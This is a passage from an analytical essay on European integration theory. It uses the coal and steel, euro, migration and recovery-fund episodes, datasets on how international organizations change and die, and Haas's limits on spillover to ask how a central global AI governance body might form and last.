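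The way France launched the Schuman Plan fits the founding-moment view. US secretary of state Dean Acheson described the French cabinet's "exceptional speed and secrecy" in *Telegram from Dean Acheson to James E. Webb on the Schuman Plan* (1950). The French had not told the British, and defended the secrecy as the only way to avoid endless delay. A few people made a large choice before the usual opponents could organize. But there was no new disaster, since the war had ended five years earlier, and the immediate pressure came from a deadline.

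The plan also suited both main governments. France would keep the say over German steel that it was otherwise about to lose, and West Germany would exchange foreign control for a shared authority in which it was an equal. In a paper of 28 May, the British Foreign Office (1951) recommended abolishing the Allied limits on German steel production as soon as practicable after the coal and steel treaty took effect.

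Earlier cooperation contributed mainly by disappointing people. Monnet complained that two years of talks in the OEEC, the Brussels defence pact and the Council of Europe had brought no real progress. He concluded that councils of sovereign states could not create a united Europe. A neofunctionalist could count this as dissatisfaction leading to a demand for more authority, but the urgency came from German steel, which none of the three bodies controlled. The International Authority for the Ruhr did deal with coal and steel, but the Allies had imposed it on defeated Germany. This case fits Schmitter's admission that neofunctionalism is poor at predicting the start of integration.

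### The euro crisis and "failing forward"

The Maastricht Treaty created a single currency but left budgets and bank supervision to national governments. Jones, Kelemen and Meunier (2016), in *Failing Forward?*, argue that governments wanted different things and so could agree only on a minimum. The gaps this left later helped to cause a crisis, in which governments again agreed on a minimum. Each round deepened integration and left new gaps for the next. Jones and colleagues call this pattern "failing forward". They use the state-interest view to explain each bargain and the spillover view to explain why integration deepened over time.

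The shock came from the American mortgage market in 2007. European governments rescued their banks, and investors then stopped lending cheaply to the most indebted euro countries. These countries could not devalue their currency, and the treaty did not provide for a rescue. Their banks also held large amounts of government debt, so a government's financial trouble weakened its banks, and failing banks could bankrupt the government.

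In *European economic integration in times of crisis*, Niemann and Ioannou (2015) describe how fast leaders had to act. At an emergency summit on Friday 7 May 2010, the president of Cyprus asked for a few days to think about a rescue facility. The German chancellor, Angela Merkel, refused because she wanted a decision before the markets reopened. Finance ministers agreed on a facility late on Sunday. The facility proved too small, and over the next four years governments added a permanent rescue fund, stricter budget rules and a banking union, with joint supervision and a common procedure for closing failed banks.

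Niemann and Ioannou read this as spillover. Nearly every government wanted to save the euro and considered the alternatives too costly. In 1989, the committee that planned the currency had warned that a monetary union would need closer coordination of economic policy, but this argument became common among politicians only during the crisis. Even the British finance minister, whose country did not use the euro, said a banking union was needed to make the currency more stable.

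Niemann and Ioannou's evidence on organized groups is weaker. The heads of 51 large French and German companies paid for newspaper advertisements defending the euro, and BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, called for tougher budget penalties before the Commission did. They acknowledge that they found no proof that the Commission acted because of this lobbying. They also count pressure from financial markets as political spillover, which broadens the concept beyond what Haas meant. He was describing groups that learn to look to a common institution for help, whereas investors sold bonds when they expected to lose money.

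The European Central Bank is a better example of an institution that extended its own role. In July 2012 its president, Mario Draghi, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, and the bank soon announced that it was ready to buy the bonds of countries in trouble. These commitments calmed investors for longer than the rescue fund had, and no government voted on them. Intergovernmentalists can reply that governments had deliberately made the bank independent. But governments had not agreed in the 1992 treaty that the bank should support indebted members, and many Germans thought the treaty forbade it.

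The crisis also produced different kinds of institutions. Nicoli (2019), in *Neofunctionalism revisited*, compared them using legal texts and a survey of about 100 academics and policymakers, many of whom had helped to set up the institutions. On a six-point scale of how far each reform advanced integration, the rescue fund scored 4.4 and joint bank supervision 4.7. On a five-point scale from intergovernmental to supranational control, the fund scored 1.6 and supervision 3.3. In Schmitter's terms, supervision was spillover, while the fund was spill-around, a new task that governments kept under their own control.

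According to Nicoli, the lending countries insisted on a veto because the fund used public money and doing nothing would have hurt some countries more than others. Supervision needed protection from governments that might favour their own banks. Moravcsik would predict the same, since he expects governments to delegate where they are most tempted to cheat.

### The migration crisis

In *European Integration (Theory) in Times of Crisis*, Frank Schimmelfennig argues that the euro crisis and the Schengen crisis, which began in 2015, started in much the same way. In both, a shock from outside the EU exposed a gap that governments already knew about, and they fought over who should bear the burden while the public watched closely.

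Under the Schengen system of open internal borders, the country where an asylum seeker first arrived was normally responsible for the application. When arrivals surged, Greece and Italy could not cope and let many people travel north unregistered. Germany and Sweden, where many wanted to settle, joined the frontline states in asking other countries to take some of the refugees, but those off the main routes refused.

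By June 2017 governments had carried out only an eighth of the relocations they had agreed on. The Commission proposed letting Frontex, the EU's border agency, send guards to a country's border without its government's consent. The final law instead let other members restore their own border checks if a country failed to cooperate. Six countries, including Germany and France, had brought back checks at some internal borders. The EU reduced arrivals mainly by paying Turkey to hold people back.

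Like the intergovernmentalists, Schimmelfennig explains the different outcomes mainly by the cost of letting each system collapse. In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS estimated that leaving the euro would cost a weaker economy 40 to 50 per cent of its annual output in the first year, and Germany 20 to 25 per cent. The highest estimate for the end of Schengen was 0.2 per cent a year. If saving either system cost a reluctant government 2 per cent of output, the government would pay to save the euro but not Schengen. The UBS figures are rough, but even if they were ten times too high, losing the euro would still have cost far more than losing Schengen.

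A second factor was supranational capacity, the powers and money that common institutions already had. The ECB could act alone, while Frontex and the EU's asylum office could do little without governments. Schimmelfennig thinks capacity mattered less than the damage a collapse would do, but the comparison cannot show this, because the euro had more capacity behind it and its collapse would also have done more damage.

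Tanja Börzel and Thomas Risse argue in *From the euro to the Schengen crises* (2017) that neofunctionalism and intergovernmentalism can explain the euro reforms but not the stalemate over migration, which they explain by identity politics. In *From market integration to core state powers* (2018), Jachtenfuchs and Genschel instead emphasize that governments found it very hard to share costs through common institutions in both crises, because money and borders are both central to state power.

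Later events suggest that identity did matter. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, governments took about a week to activate a 2001 law they had never used, which gave Ukrainians the right to live and work in the EU. By the end of 2023 it protected more than four million people, far more than had applied for asylum in 2015. These refugees had no more power over governments than the earlier ones, and the EU's agencies were still weak. Sympathy for a neighbour under attack explains the response better than either of Schimmelfennig's factors. However, governments gave the EU no new authority this time.

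The broader asylum reform came in May 2024. Each member state must now help the countries under most pressure, but may choose whether to take in asylum seekers, pay money or send other support. The gap exposed in 2015 led to new rules nine years later, but those rules still let reluctant governments avoid taking in asylum seekers, which they had refused to do at the time.

### The recovery fund of 2020

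COVID-19 was a shock that European integration had not caused. It hit Italy and Spain early, and both had less room to borrow than Germany. In May 2020 France and Germany proposed €500 billion in grants, which the Commission would finance by borrowing on behalf of the Union. Austria, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden wanted loans instead. In July, after more than four days of talks, leaders agreed on €390 billion in grants and €360 billion in loans.

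Germany had rejected large-scale joint borrowing throughout the euro crisis, then changed its position within weeks in 2020, which fits the founding-moment view. The bargaining over grants was ordinary intergovernmental politics. Germany also had an economic reason to agree, because a long slump in Italy and Spain would have hurt its exporters and put the euro at risk again.

Earlier integration had given governments a method of borrowing that they could expand. In 2010, the Commission had been able to borrow up to €60 billion for the first euro rescue mechanism. Jones, Kelemen and Meunier (2021) point out in *Failing forward?* that it also borrowed in 2020 to support national job-protection schemes, which strengthened its case for issuing the larger debt. But governments did not use the permanent rescue fund they had built for countries in financial trouble, because its loans came with conditions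 that had become politically toxic in southern Europe.

Scholars disagree about how big a step the new fund was. According to Jones and colleagues, Martin Rhodes thinks leaders agreed to much more than the lowest common denominator. David Howarth and Lucia Quaglia argue that the fund is too small to steer the economy, was not designed to fix the euro's imbalances, and is officially temporary. They see it as another case of failing forward. Both judgments can be right, since Germany made a large concession in accepting the fund, but the euro was still left without a permanent common budget for downturns.

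### Different theories, same predictions

The table shows how each account would explain the four episodes.

| Episode | Founding-moment view | Spillover view | State-interest view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal and steel, 1950–51 | A few people acted fast, though without a new shock | There was little earlier integration to build on | France and West Germany both gained |
| Euro crisis | The shock made rejected measures acceptable | A shared currency created the need for them | Collapse would have cost more than a rescue |
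| Migration crisis | An opening closed before governments agreed on reform | Open borders created a need, but not a strong enough one | Countries off the routes lost little by refusing |
| Recovery fund | Germany dropped an old objection within weeks | The Commission could already borrow | Germany needed its partners to recover |

The state-interest view has no clear failure in the table, partly because scholars worked out what governments wanted after seeing what they did. Schimmelfennig, who published an intergovernmentalist account of the euro crisis in 2015, concedes that intergovernmentalism correctly predicts the outcomes of the euro and migration crises. He objects that this approach starts from the governments' wish to save the euro. Neofunctionalists can explain that wish. The euro encouraged northern banks to lend to southern Europe, so by 2010 a Greek default threatened French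 and German banks too.

Neofunctionalists share this advantage with the founding-moment view. High exit costs are a form of path dependence, and Schimmelfennig takes much of the argument from Paul Pierson. Neofunctionalism's distinctive claim is that interest groups and common institutions press for more integration. The ECB is strong evidence for this claim, and the employers' lobbying is suggestive. The Commission offers less support, because Niemann and Ioannou found that it did little to promote new ideas in the first years of the euro crisis.

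### Does spillover create the pressure and crisis set the timing?

Many scholars of Europe now combine the two accounts. They argue that partial integration creates problems that governments put up with for years, until a shock forces them to act. The banking union is the best example. Leaders agreed on joint supervision in June 2012, when Spain was close to losing affordable credit. Governments kept that promise after the ECB had calmed the markets, passing the necessary laws in 2013 and 2014, but they were unwilling to go further once the panic was over. The Commission proposed common deposit insurance in November 2015, and ten years later governments had still not agreed to it.

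The migration crisis shows that a gap and a shock are not enough to produce further integration. In their 2021 article, Jones and colleagues expect failing forward when a crisis is severe, unfamiliar and widely shared, when the EU already has some but not full authority in the area, and when going back to national solutions would be expensive. The last condition separates the euro from Schengen, where governments could simply restore border checks. But expense does not always prevent a return to national solutions, since Britain left the EU despite the cost.

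Combining spillover and crisis also fails to explain some advances. The Coal and Steel Community did not repair an earlier scheme, and the Single European Act of 1986 followed years of slow growth rather than an emergency. The Act does fit the spillover part of the explanation, because governments had removed tariffs but left many other barriers to trade. But its timing owes more to Jacques Delors and to a change of policy in France.

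A fair test would require researchers to list the gaps before a crisis reveals them. This is difficult because, as Jones and colleagues admit, there may be no objective definition of a complete arrangement. Researchers could use officials' public warnings instead. Suppose officials had warned of serious gaps in 40 policy areas, and shocks hit 20 of them over the next decade. If governments then gave the EU new authority in 10 of the 20 areas with a shock and 9 of the 20 without, crises would explain almost nothing about timing. If the numbers were 10 and 1, the claim that crises explain timing would look strong. The claim that existing gaps also matter would fail if shocks brought new authority just as often in areas where nobody had warned of a gap.

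Researchers would also need to record which countries joined each reform. Schimmelfennig (2023), in *Cascading opt-outs?*, found that the euro crisis increased differentiation, meaning that some members integrated further than others, while the migration crisis left it unchanged. Closer integration among the countries that use the euro can widen the gap between them and other members, so counting every reform as progress for the whole Union would overstate the effect of crises.

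The recovery fund shows how a temporary measure can influence later decisions without creating a need for them. In May 2025 EU governments agreed to lend member states up to €150 billion for defence, again using money that the Commission would borrow. They acted because of Russia's war and doubts about American protection, but the recovery fund had made this method easier to use again by showing that the Commission could borrow on a large scale.

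## Do international organizations change in steps or in bursts?

The European Union is unusual because few other international organizations have a court whose rulings bind their members or pass laws by majority vote. Researchers have built datasets covering dozens or hundreds of organizations to find out how they normally change. A good case study better explains why governments acted in a particular year, but these datasets show how common an outcome is.

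### Measuring a burst

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed punctuated equilibrium theory in 1993 to explain American public policy. They argued that governments can attend to only a few problems at a time, and that their procedures make change difficult. A policy may therefore stay the same for years while circumstances change, until politicians notice and make a large correction. The theory resembles the founding-moment view, but it is about what governments pay attention to and does not imply that the results last.

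Suppose two organizations each increase the share of their decisions that deal with AI by 20 percentage points over ten years. The table shows each year's change.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady organization | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Bursty organization | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both average 2 points a year. On a graph of how often each size of change occurs, the bursty organization has a tall peak near zero and one value far to the right. With more years of data, a pattern like this produces a distribution with a tall centre and fat tails. Statisticians measure it with kurtosis:

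kurtosis = average of (x − m)⁴ ÷ [average of (x − m)²]²

Here x is the change in a given year and m is the average change. A normal distribution, or bell curve, has a kurtosis of 3. The steady organization has a kurtosis of 1.7 and the bursty one has a kurtosis of 8.0.

Kurtosis raises each year's deviation from the mean to the fourth power, so a single extreme year can dominate the result. Researchers with short series therefore prefer L-kurtosis, which they calculate from the ranked values without raising them to a power. L-kurtosis is about 0.12 for a normal distribution, −0.07 for the steady organization and 0.87 for the bursty one.

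Neither measure depends on the order of the years, so the bursty organization would score the same if its big change had come in year 1. An organization whose interest in AI jumped one year and collapsed the next would also score high. A high score is therefore evidence of sudden change, but it doesn't indicate whether the change lasted.

### The agendas of five organizations

Lundgren, Squatrito and Tallberg (2017), in *Stability and change in international policy-making*, made the first comparison of this kind across several international organizations. The conference version (Lundgren, Squatrito and colleagues, 2016) covers 18,523 decisions from 1980 to 2015 by the African Union and its predecessor, the European Union, the Organization of American States (OAS), the Organization of Islamic Cooperation (OIC) and the UN General Assembly.

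A computer sorted the decisions into 16 topics by keyword. The researchers then calculated how much each main topic's share of the agenda changed from year to year. They also sorted samples from four of the organizations by hand, and on average 78 per cent of the hand-sorted topic shares were within five percentage points of the computer's.

The changes in all five organizations departed from the bell curve that smooth adjustment to events should have produced. Their L-kurtosis scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.36, while earlier research had found scores of 0.25 to 0.29 for laws and bills in the United States, Denmark and Belgium. International organizations thus seem only slightly more prone to bursts than national legislatures.

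To explain why the organizations differ, Lundgren and colleagues ranked them by institutional friction, meaning the obstacles to making a decision. An organization scores higher if its voting rules are demanding, it has many members, and those members differ widely in wealth, size, political system and culture. The table also compares each organization before and after a year in which its friction may have changed.

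| Organization | Members | Friction | L-kurtosis, whole period | Dividing year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 28 | 4 | 0.23 | 1999 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| OAS | 35 | 6 | 0.30 | 1994 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| African Union | 54 | 8 | 0.31 | 2002 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| OIC | 57 | 11 | 0.35 | 1991 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| United Nations | 193 | 13 | 0.36 | 1991 | 0.46 | 0.22 |

The correlation between friction and L-kurtosis is 0.93, but it is based on only five cases. The two largest organizations are also the two most diverse, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from that of disagreement.

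After the Cold War, the UN's score fell to about the level of the European Union's, although the UN had several times as many members. This suggests that agreement among the major powers matters more than the number of member states. The OIC's score rose as it admitted new members and the rivalry between its leading states became more open.

The OAS fits less well. Many of its members became democracies, so the researchers' index predicts a smoother agenda, but its score rose slightly. They point to new disputes over free trade, which the index leaves out. This may be right, but they could have explained almost any result this way.

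*Introducing the Intergovernmental Policy Output Dataset (IPOD)* (Lundgren, Squatrito and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test on 13 organizations and nearly 37,000 decisions, which assistants classified by hand. The correlation between friction and bursts was weaker, at 0.73, but still clear. However, the European Union, which had the smoothest agenda of the original five, now had a burstier one than the Association of Southeast Asian Nations or the Andean Community. The general link looks fairly solid, but any single organization's score depends a good deal on the data and the comparison group.

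A burst of decisions also does not necessarily mean a gain in authority. In the 2023 dataset, binding decisions fell from more than 80 per cent of the total in the 1980s to 52 per cent after 2000, as the organizations issued more declarations. Only 3.6 per cent of all decisions concerned an organization's own basic rules or structure. If the General Assembly passed two resolutions on AI this year and thirty next year, researchers would record a large burst, even if no government or company had any new obligations.

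### How much authority organizations have

Liesbet Hooghe, Gary Marks and their colleagues measure authority more directly. *Measuring International Authority* (2017) scores 76 organizations for every year from 1950, or from their founding, to 2010. Their later release, *International authority* (2023), extends the scores to 2019.

States can delegate authority to an agent, such as a secretariat or court, or pool it by deciding together and giving up their individual vetoes. In an AI organization, a secretariat that could choose which developers to inspect would have delegated authority, while a council that could order an inspection by a two-thirds vote would have pooled authority.

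Delegation and pooling do not always go together. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, found more of both in organizations with many members. But organizations that dealt with a wide range of subjects had more delegation and less pooling. A secretariat saves governments a lot of work in a complicated organization, while a government that cannot predict which subjects will come up has good reason to keep its veto. Majority voting might therefore be easier to adopt in an AI body with a narrow task than in one that could deal with any AI risk.

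Rodríguez Alcázar and Jetschke report an emerging consensus that the authority of international organizations has grown over time. It is still modest. Lundgren and colleagues report that the organizations in the Hooghe and Marks data that deal with several subjects average 0.23 for both delegation and pooling, on a scale from 0 to 1. Powers to monitor states and enforce decisions also tend to be weaker than powers to set the agenda or settle disputes. A central AI body would need monitoring powers above all, because one of its main jobs would be verification.

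An average across organizations cannot show whether each one gained authority gradually or suddenly. Suppose each of the 76 organizations gained 0.1 points in one jump, but at different times over seventy years. Each jump would raise the average by only about 0.001 points, so a graph of the average would slope gently upwards.

Looking at one organization at a time creates the opposite problem. The scores are based on formal rules, so they can rise only when members change those rules, and growth will always look like a series of steps. They don't capture changes like the one during SARS, when WHO staff used powers that states approved only later. A better test would compare how much of each organization's present authority comes from its founding treaty and how much from later amendments. If the founding-moment view is right, the founding treaty's share should be large.

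Growth can also spread authority out. Jetschke and Standaert studied 236 treaties of 98 regional organizations from 1945 to 2016 and found that authority became less concentrated as the organizations took on more tasks. They had expected it to collect in the most capable organs. An AI organization that grew this way might divide its authority among a secretariat, a council, a court and several expert committees.

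### How often organizations die

Claims about lock-in usually rest on organizations that still exist. In *Death of international organizations*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) instead traced 561 organizations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005, and found that 218 (39 per cent) no longer existed by 2015. Those 218 lasted 23 years on average, and about half ended within twenty years.

Cooperation sometimes continued after an organization ended. A successor with a substantially different membership or mandate replaced 61 of the organizations, as the United Nations replaced the League of Nations. Another 40 merged with other organizations or were absorbed by them. Members formally dissolved 58 and let 48 lapse into inactivity, while only four reached an expiry date in their treaty. The cause is unknown for the rest. In the replacements and mergers, which make up nearly half the cases,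 governments probably still wanted some of the work done but not under the original rules. This fits poorly with path dependence, which implies that states will usually repair an old organization because starting again takes too much money and effort.

International organizations also die in bursts. A quarter of existing organizations died in the 1930s and 29 per cent in the 1940s. The share rose from 5 per cent in the 1980s to 18 per cent in the 1990s, after the Cold War. Governments founded many new organizations just after each world war, as the founding-moment view would predict, but fewer around the end of the Cold War, when the total number of organizations shrank. A large upheaval can therefore end old institutions without producing many new ones.

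*What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020) finds that international organizations are most likely to die in their first thirty years, and that the risk levels off at around fifty years. During and just after the Second World War, 55 per cent of organizations less than ten years old died, about twice the rate for all organizations. But young organizations did only slightly worse than the rest in the Great Depression, and no worse around the First World War.

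Path dependence predicts that an organization's risk of death falls with age, but the average risk can fall even if no organization becomes any safer. Suppose half of all new organizations face a 5 per cent risk of death each year and half face 1 per cent, and these risks never change. The average risk starts at 3 per cent. After thirty years most of the higher-risk organizations have gone, so the average among the survivors is 1.9 per cent.

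Eilstrup-Sangiovanni concludes that international organizations are less durable than theories of lock-in suggest, but more durable than they would be if they only reflected the current interests of powerful states. The WHO's regional offices show that a founding compromise can last for decades, but given the death rate of international organizations, it would be wrong to assume that a new organization's compromise will last that long.

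### Base rates for an AI body

None of these datasets can show how likely a crisis is to lead to a central AI body, because they leave out crises after which governments founded no organization.

The data are more useful for estimating whether an organization would survive after its founding. Of the 561 organizations, 47 (about 8 per cent) died within ten years. Roughly 20 per cent died within twenty years, and the true rate is probably higher, because Eilstrup-Sangiovanni stopped counting before the newest organizations had reached that age. These figures would apply to WAICO once its treaty is in force, but not to the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue or the network of AI testing institutes, which have no founding treaties. Earlier research covering 1981 to 1992 found that bodies set up by other organizations died more often than those founded directly by states.

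Security organizations have been more than twice as likely to cease to exist as technical ones, such as the Universal Postal Union, which has survived both world wars. A central AI body would belong partly to each group. Standards for testing models resemble the technical work that states still need when they are on bad terms, while inspections that affect the balance of power between the United States and China resemble arms control. If the body did both, a dispute over inspections could also end the standards work, which might have survived in a separate organization.

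The datasets that cover decisions leave out specialized organizations, which a central AI body would be, so their results apply to it less directly. If they do apply, the founders would have to weigh responsiveness against durability when choosing members. Organizations with many different members change their agendas more abruptly, after longer periods of neglect, but they also last longer. A small group around the United States and China could respond to a new danger more quickly, provided the two agreed, but it might not survive if either left. An organization with 150 members could survive losing several, but it might take years to turn its attention to a risk its founders had not foreseen.

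## Does European integration theory apply to global AI governance?

Ernst Haas developed neofunctionalism from a study of six neighbouring countries in Western Europe. He soon asked, in *International Integration* (1961), whether the methods of Luxembourg, Paris and Brussels could also work in Accra, Bangkok and Cairo, or at the United Nations in New York. A central AI body would have more in common with the United Nations than with the Coal and Steel Community, so the limits that theorists set for their own theory are important here.

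### Haas on the wider world

Haas distinguished three ways for an organization to settle a disagreement. Suppose three governments want AI oversight at levels 2, 5 and 9. If they bargain as in an ordinary diplomatic conference, they end up at 2, the level the least willing government wants. If they split the difference, they settle between 5 and 6. If a secretariat widens the deal to another subject, as in cultivated spillover, the least willing government may accept a higher level. Haas saw this ability as the main strength of the European Communities.

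Haas thought spillover depended on industrial economies, groups that were free to organize, and political parties with similar ideas in each country. In a 1961 article, he wrote that regions outside Europe would "obey impulses peculiar to them", and he expected to find no universal "law of integration" (quoted in Ruggie, Katzenstein and colleagues, 2005, *Transformations in World Politics*). Niemann and Schmitter cite the same article as evidence that early neofunctionalists wanted a general theory. These readings are compatible if Haas expected spillover wherever the right conditions existed but thought those conditions were rare. Niemann and Schmitter accept that the theory assumes democratic governments and fairly developed, diversified economies.

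Haas's one long study of a global organization was *Beyond the Nation-State* (1964), on the International Labour Organization (ILO). He asked whether the practical work of such organizations was leading them to supersede nation-states. The introduction to a later edition (Ruggie et al., 2008, *Beyond the nation state*) explains why he chose the ILO. It dated from 1919, so it had a long record, and its subject, the relationship between labour and capital, was close to the concerns of the groups involved in European integration. It also gives employers and unions votes alongside governments. These features made the ILO one of the likelier places outside Europe for organized interests to push governments towards common authority.

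Haas examined how far members and staff of the International Labour Organization (ILO) agreed on its mission and how independent its secretariat was. He also classified more than forty years of labour conventions. The ILO had built up a meaningful body of labour law and helped connect unions and other groups across borders. But Ruggie, Katzenstein and their co-authors report that the conventions had few of the effects Haas had predicted. Governments, employers and unions wanted different things, so they agreed mainly on neutral technical services, and the staff had little room to lead.

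The ILO is only one organization. Haas had planned to compare it with the UN's food agency but left Geneva early because of illness in the family. Still, the ILO gives us reason not to expect too much from an AI council on which companies sit beside governments. It had that arrangement, with formal votes, and spillover did not follow.

### Latin America and the need for a leader

In *Economics and Differential Patterns of Political Integration* (1964), Haas and Philippe Schmitter asked whether an economic union leads automatically to political unity. They proposed nine conditions that make it more likely:

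- Before the union: the members' relative size and power, the amount of trade between them, the freedom of different groups to compete for influence, and how well the aims of their elites fit together.
- At its founding: the governments' purposes and the powers they give the union.
- Afterwards: how members take decisions, how fast their trade grows, and how well governments adapt in a crisis.

According to Sebesta's *Integración y desarrollo* (2021), Haas used Latin America to test generalizations drawn from the European Coal and Steel Community. Two trade schemes had begun there in 1960, one in Central America and one covering Mexico and much of South America. Their members traded less with one another than the Europeans did and had fewer independent interest groups. Haas and Schmitter looked for substitutes among government economists, known as *técnicos*, and the staff of the UN's regional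 economic commission, who had driven the negotiations.

They also thought unequal gains could help by causing a crisis, which might lead to either stronger institutions or disintegration. In Central America it led to disintegration. Honduras complained that its neighbours were getting most of the benefits, fought a short war with El Salvador in 1969 and left the common market the following year. The larger scheme missed its deadlines for free trade, and a looser association replaced it in 1980. The *técnicos* had been able to design the schemes, but too few groups had a stake in defending them. The experts in AI testing institutes could be in a similar position.

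The political scientist Walter Mattli later judged that several of Haas's insights apply well outside Europe, but faulted the method of some later work. Mattli's *The Logic of Regional Integration* (1999) reduces the conditions for integration to demand and supply. Businesses must expect large gains from common rules, and political leaders must be willing and able to provide those rules. Leaders are more willing when their economies are in trouble, since leaders whose economies are doing well have little reason to give up authority. They are more able when the group has an undisputed leading state, which can set the common standard and compensate members that lose out.

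Prussia played this role in the nineteenth-century German customs union, though German unification still took a war. Haas and Schmitter note that Prussia's market was far larger than the other members', and that it sometimes accepted short-term losses to keep them satisfied.

By Mattli's test, there is some demand for common AI rules, but the conditions for supplying them are poor. The United States is the leading AI power, but China disputes its leadership, and the American government has little reason to share control over its AI companies while they are thriving.

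### What Europe had and what AI has

All six founders of the Coal and Steel Community were democracies with market economies. *International Integration*, an encyclopedia article by Haas, Hanreider and colleagues with the same title as the 1961 paper, explains why this mattered. Politicians and officials in open societies can work inside a common institution without seeming to betray their followers, while closed elites rarely have that flexibility. In China, companies and unions cannot organize independently to press the government for a treaty. The US-China case therefore differs in kind from the European one, while the network of AI testing institutes, most of whose ten founders are democracies, differs from it in degree.

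Similar political systems do not guarantee integration, however. The encyclopedia article also predicted that communist Eastern Europe would integrate through joint economic planning, because its ruling parties shared a programme. The region's economic organization, Comecon, achieved much less than the European Community and dissolved in 1991.

The six founding members also traded heavily with one another. There is plenty of exchange in AI too, since a leading model may run on chips that an American company designs and a Taiwanese company makes with Dutch machines. But governments sometimes respond to dependence by trying to reduce it. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) describes how the United States has restricted chip exports to hinder Chinese AI, while China and the European Union have tried to build up their own capacity. The volume of exchange differs from early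 Europe's in degree, but a more serious difference is that European governments were removing barriers to trade in the goods they integrated.

Companies that sell AI in many countries have an interest in common rules. Suppose a developer spends $5 million a year complying with each of 20 national rulebooks, or $100 million in total. If it could follow a single rulebook for $30 million, it would save $70 million. But if the common body also had inspectors who delayed a release by a month, at a cost of $200 million, the developer would be $130 million worse off than under the national rulebooks, so it would lobby for the common rulebook and against the inspectors.

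Roberts and colleagues make a similar point about private standards bodies, where the companies with the most influence have the least to gain from strict protections. The digital rights group Access Now left one industry-led partnership in 2020 after concluding that the partnership had not changed its corporate members' attitudes. European steelmakers also disliked being policed, so the European and AI cases differ in degree. Hospitals, banks and insurers that depend on AI might want stricter verification than developers do, but they would have to organize across borders.

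The difference over courts is larger, and for a global body it is a difference of kind rather than degree. Companies and individuals could reach the European Court of Justice through their national courts, and their cases helped build European law. No global court gives private parties a similar route for AI. The closest equivalent is in investment treaties, including some that the United States and China have signed, which let foreign companies take governments to arbitration. But arbitrators mostly award money, and their rulings do not bind later tribunals. A court like Europe's also needs independent national judges who will apply its rulings against their own governments, and China lacks such judges. Within the EU there is no gap, because developers can challenge the Commission's decisions under the AI Act in the EU's courts.

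American troops and the NATO alliance also protected Western Europe, so governments could share authority over coal and steel with less fear of how a neighbour might use it, and could leave defence largely outside their common institutions. In AI, the United States is one of the two main rivals, and no outside power could protect either from the other if an agreement broke down. This too is a difference in kind. American allies could still integrate under American protection, but they would have little leverage over American developers.

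### Where spillover could still work

Despite these differences, spillover may still be possible in some parts of AI governance. In the encyclopedia article, Haas argued that the best starting task is specific, economically important, and impossible to complete without new powers. Mutual acceptance of AI safety tests could meet these criteria if enough depended on the results, whereas common road signs would not, because too little depends on them. The risks of AI also cross borders, since a thief who copied a model in one country could run it in another.

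Shared evaluation methods would help by giving officials in different countries the same evidence to argue about. As cooperation spread, gaps could appear in more places. Niemann and Schmitter point out that four areas of work have six possible links between them, and eight have 28. Only some of those links would create real pressure, and Hooghe and Marks point out that pressure is not enough unless people act on it.

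Expert networks could help with that. But Niemann and Schmitter find that officials begin to influence one another's views only after working together for some time, and that they influence one another much less if they distrust an important member or the subject becomes politicized. Natorski observed in 2025 that only a few states took part continuously in the most significant AI initiatives, so officials from most countries have little chance to build such working relationships.

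Haas thought cooperation was easier when a task could be kept separate from national power, so the choice of test matters too. The American and Chinese governments might compare tests of whether a model helps an amateur make a dangerous virus, since neither would want that. They would be less willing to compare tests of a model's skill at cyberattacks, which both might want to use.

Spillover is therefore most plausible among democracies that already trade AI products and recognize each other's courts. They could develop common testing and then common rules on access and security. But such a group would have authority over few of the leading developers unless the United States joined, and even then Chinese developers would remain outside.

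### Two rivals hold most of the capacity

Roberts and colleagues argued in 2024 that an agreement between China, the EU and the United States might be enough to reduce the main risks, because so few places could develop and regulate advanced AI. That would make negotiations simpler than in a field like health, where many more countries have to act.

But concentration also means that each refusal does more damage to an agreement. If thirty countries had equal shares of frontier AI development, an agreement without one of them would still cover 97 per cent of it. If two countries have half each, a refusal by either leaves half of frontier development uncovered. The reluctant country has a strong bargaining position, and the other has a good reason not to restrain itself alone.

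AI could have two leading states rather than one, each building its own group. Spillover might work within both groups, with each leader offering its partners models, chips or money in return for accepting its rules. This could make a central body harder to create, because both groups would have staff and companies with an interest in their own system. But it could also make negotiations easier, since two organized groups would need one agreement rather than dozens.

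In 1960, Britain and six other countries formed the European Free Trade Association as a rival to the European Economic Community. The encyclopedia article predicted that the Community's larger market would keep attracting them, and five of the seven joined between 1973 and 1995. This is a success for the theory, but the two groups were not preparing for a possible war with each other. The Association's members also had more to gain from joining the Community than either the United States or China would have from joining the other's organization.

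### Months against decades

Six years passed between the coal and steel treaty and the Treaty of Rome, and about 29 more before the Single European Act. If developers produced a much more capable generation of models every six months, twelve generations would appear in the first period and about 58 in the second.

Ruggie, Katzenstein and colleagues point out that Haas's theory does not say how long spillover should take, although he attached a deadline to one early forecast for Europe. Rapid progress in AI could speed up spillover by exposing gaps sooner. If a gap normally takes two years to become obvious and governments need another two to negotiate and ratify a remedy, four rounds would take sixteen years. If AI exposed each gap in three months but negotiation and ratification still took two years, four rounds would take nine years.

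Governments could go faster by letting an executive revise the rules without a new treaty. If each revision took three months, four rounds would take two years. But states would have to delegate that power at the start, when neofunctionalists expect them to trust one another least.

A fast-changing problem can also make a remedy obsolete before governments agree on it. Europe's steel tariffs were much the same problem in 1955 as in 1950. But by the time governments agreed to give inspectors access to a few large AI developers, many smaller groups might have models with the same dangerous abilities. This difference in speed from the European case is one of degree as long as governments can learn from failures and repair them, but it becomes one of kind if the first serious failure is irreversible.

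### Does the founding-moment view travel better?

The founding-moment view depends on fewer of Europe's advantages. In a crisis, a few leaders can create an institution without dense trade, active interest groups, a common court or similar political systems. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, both helped to found the United Nations in 1945.

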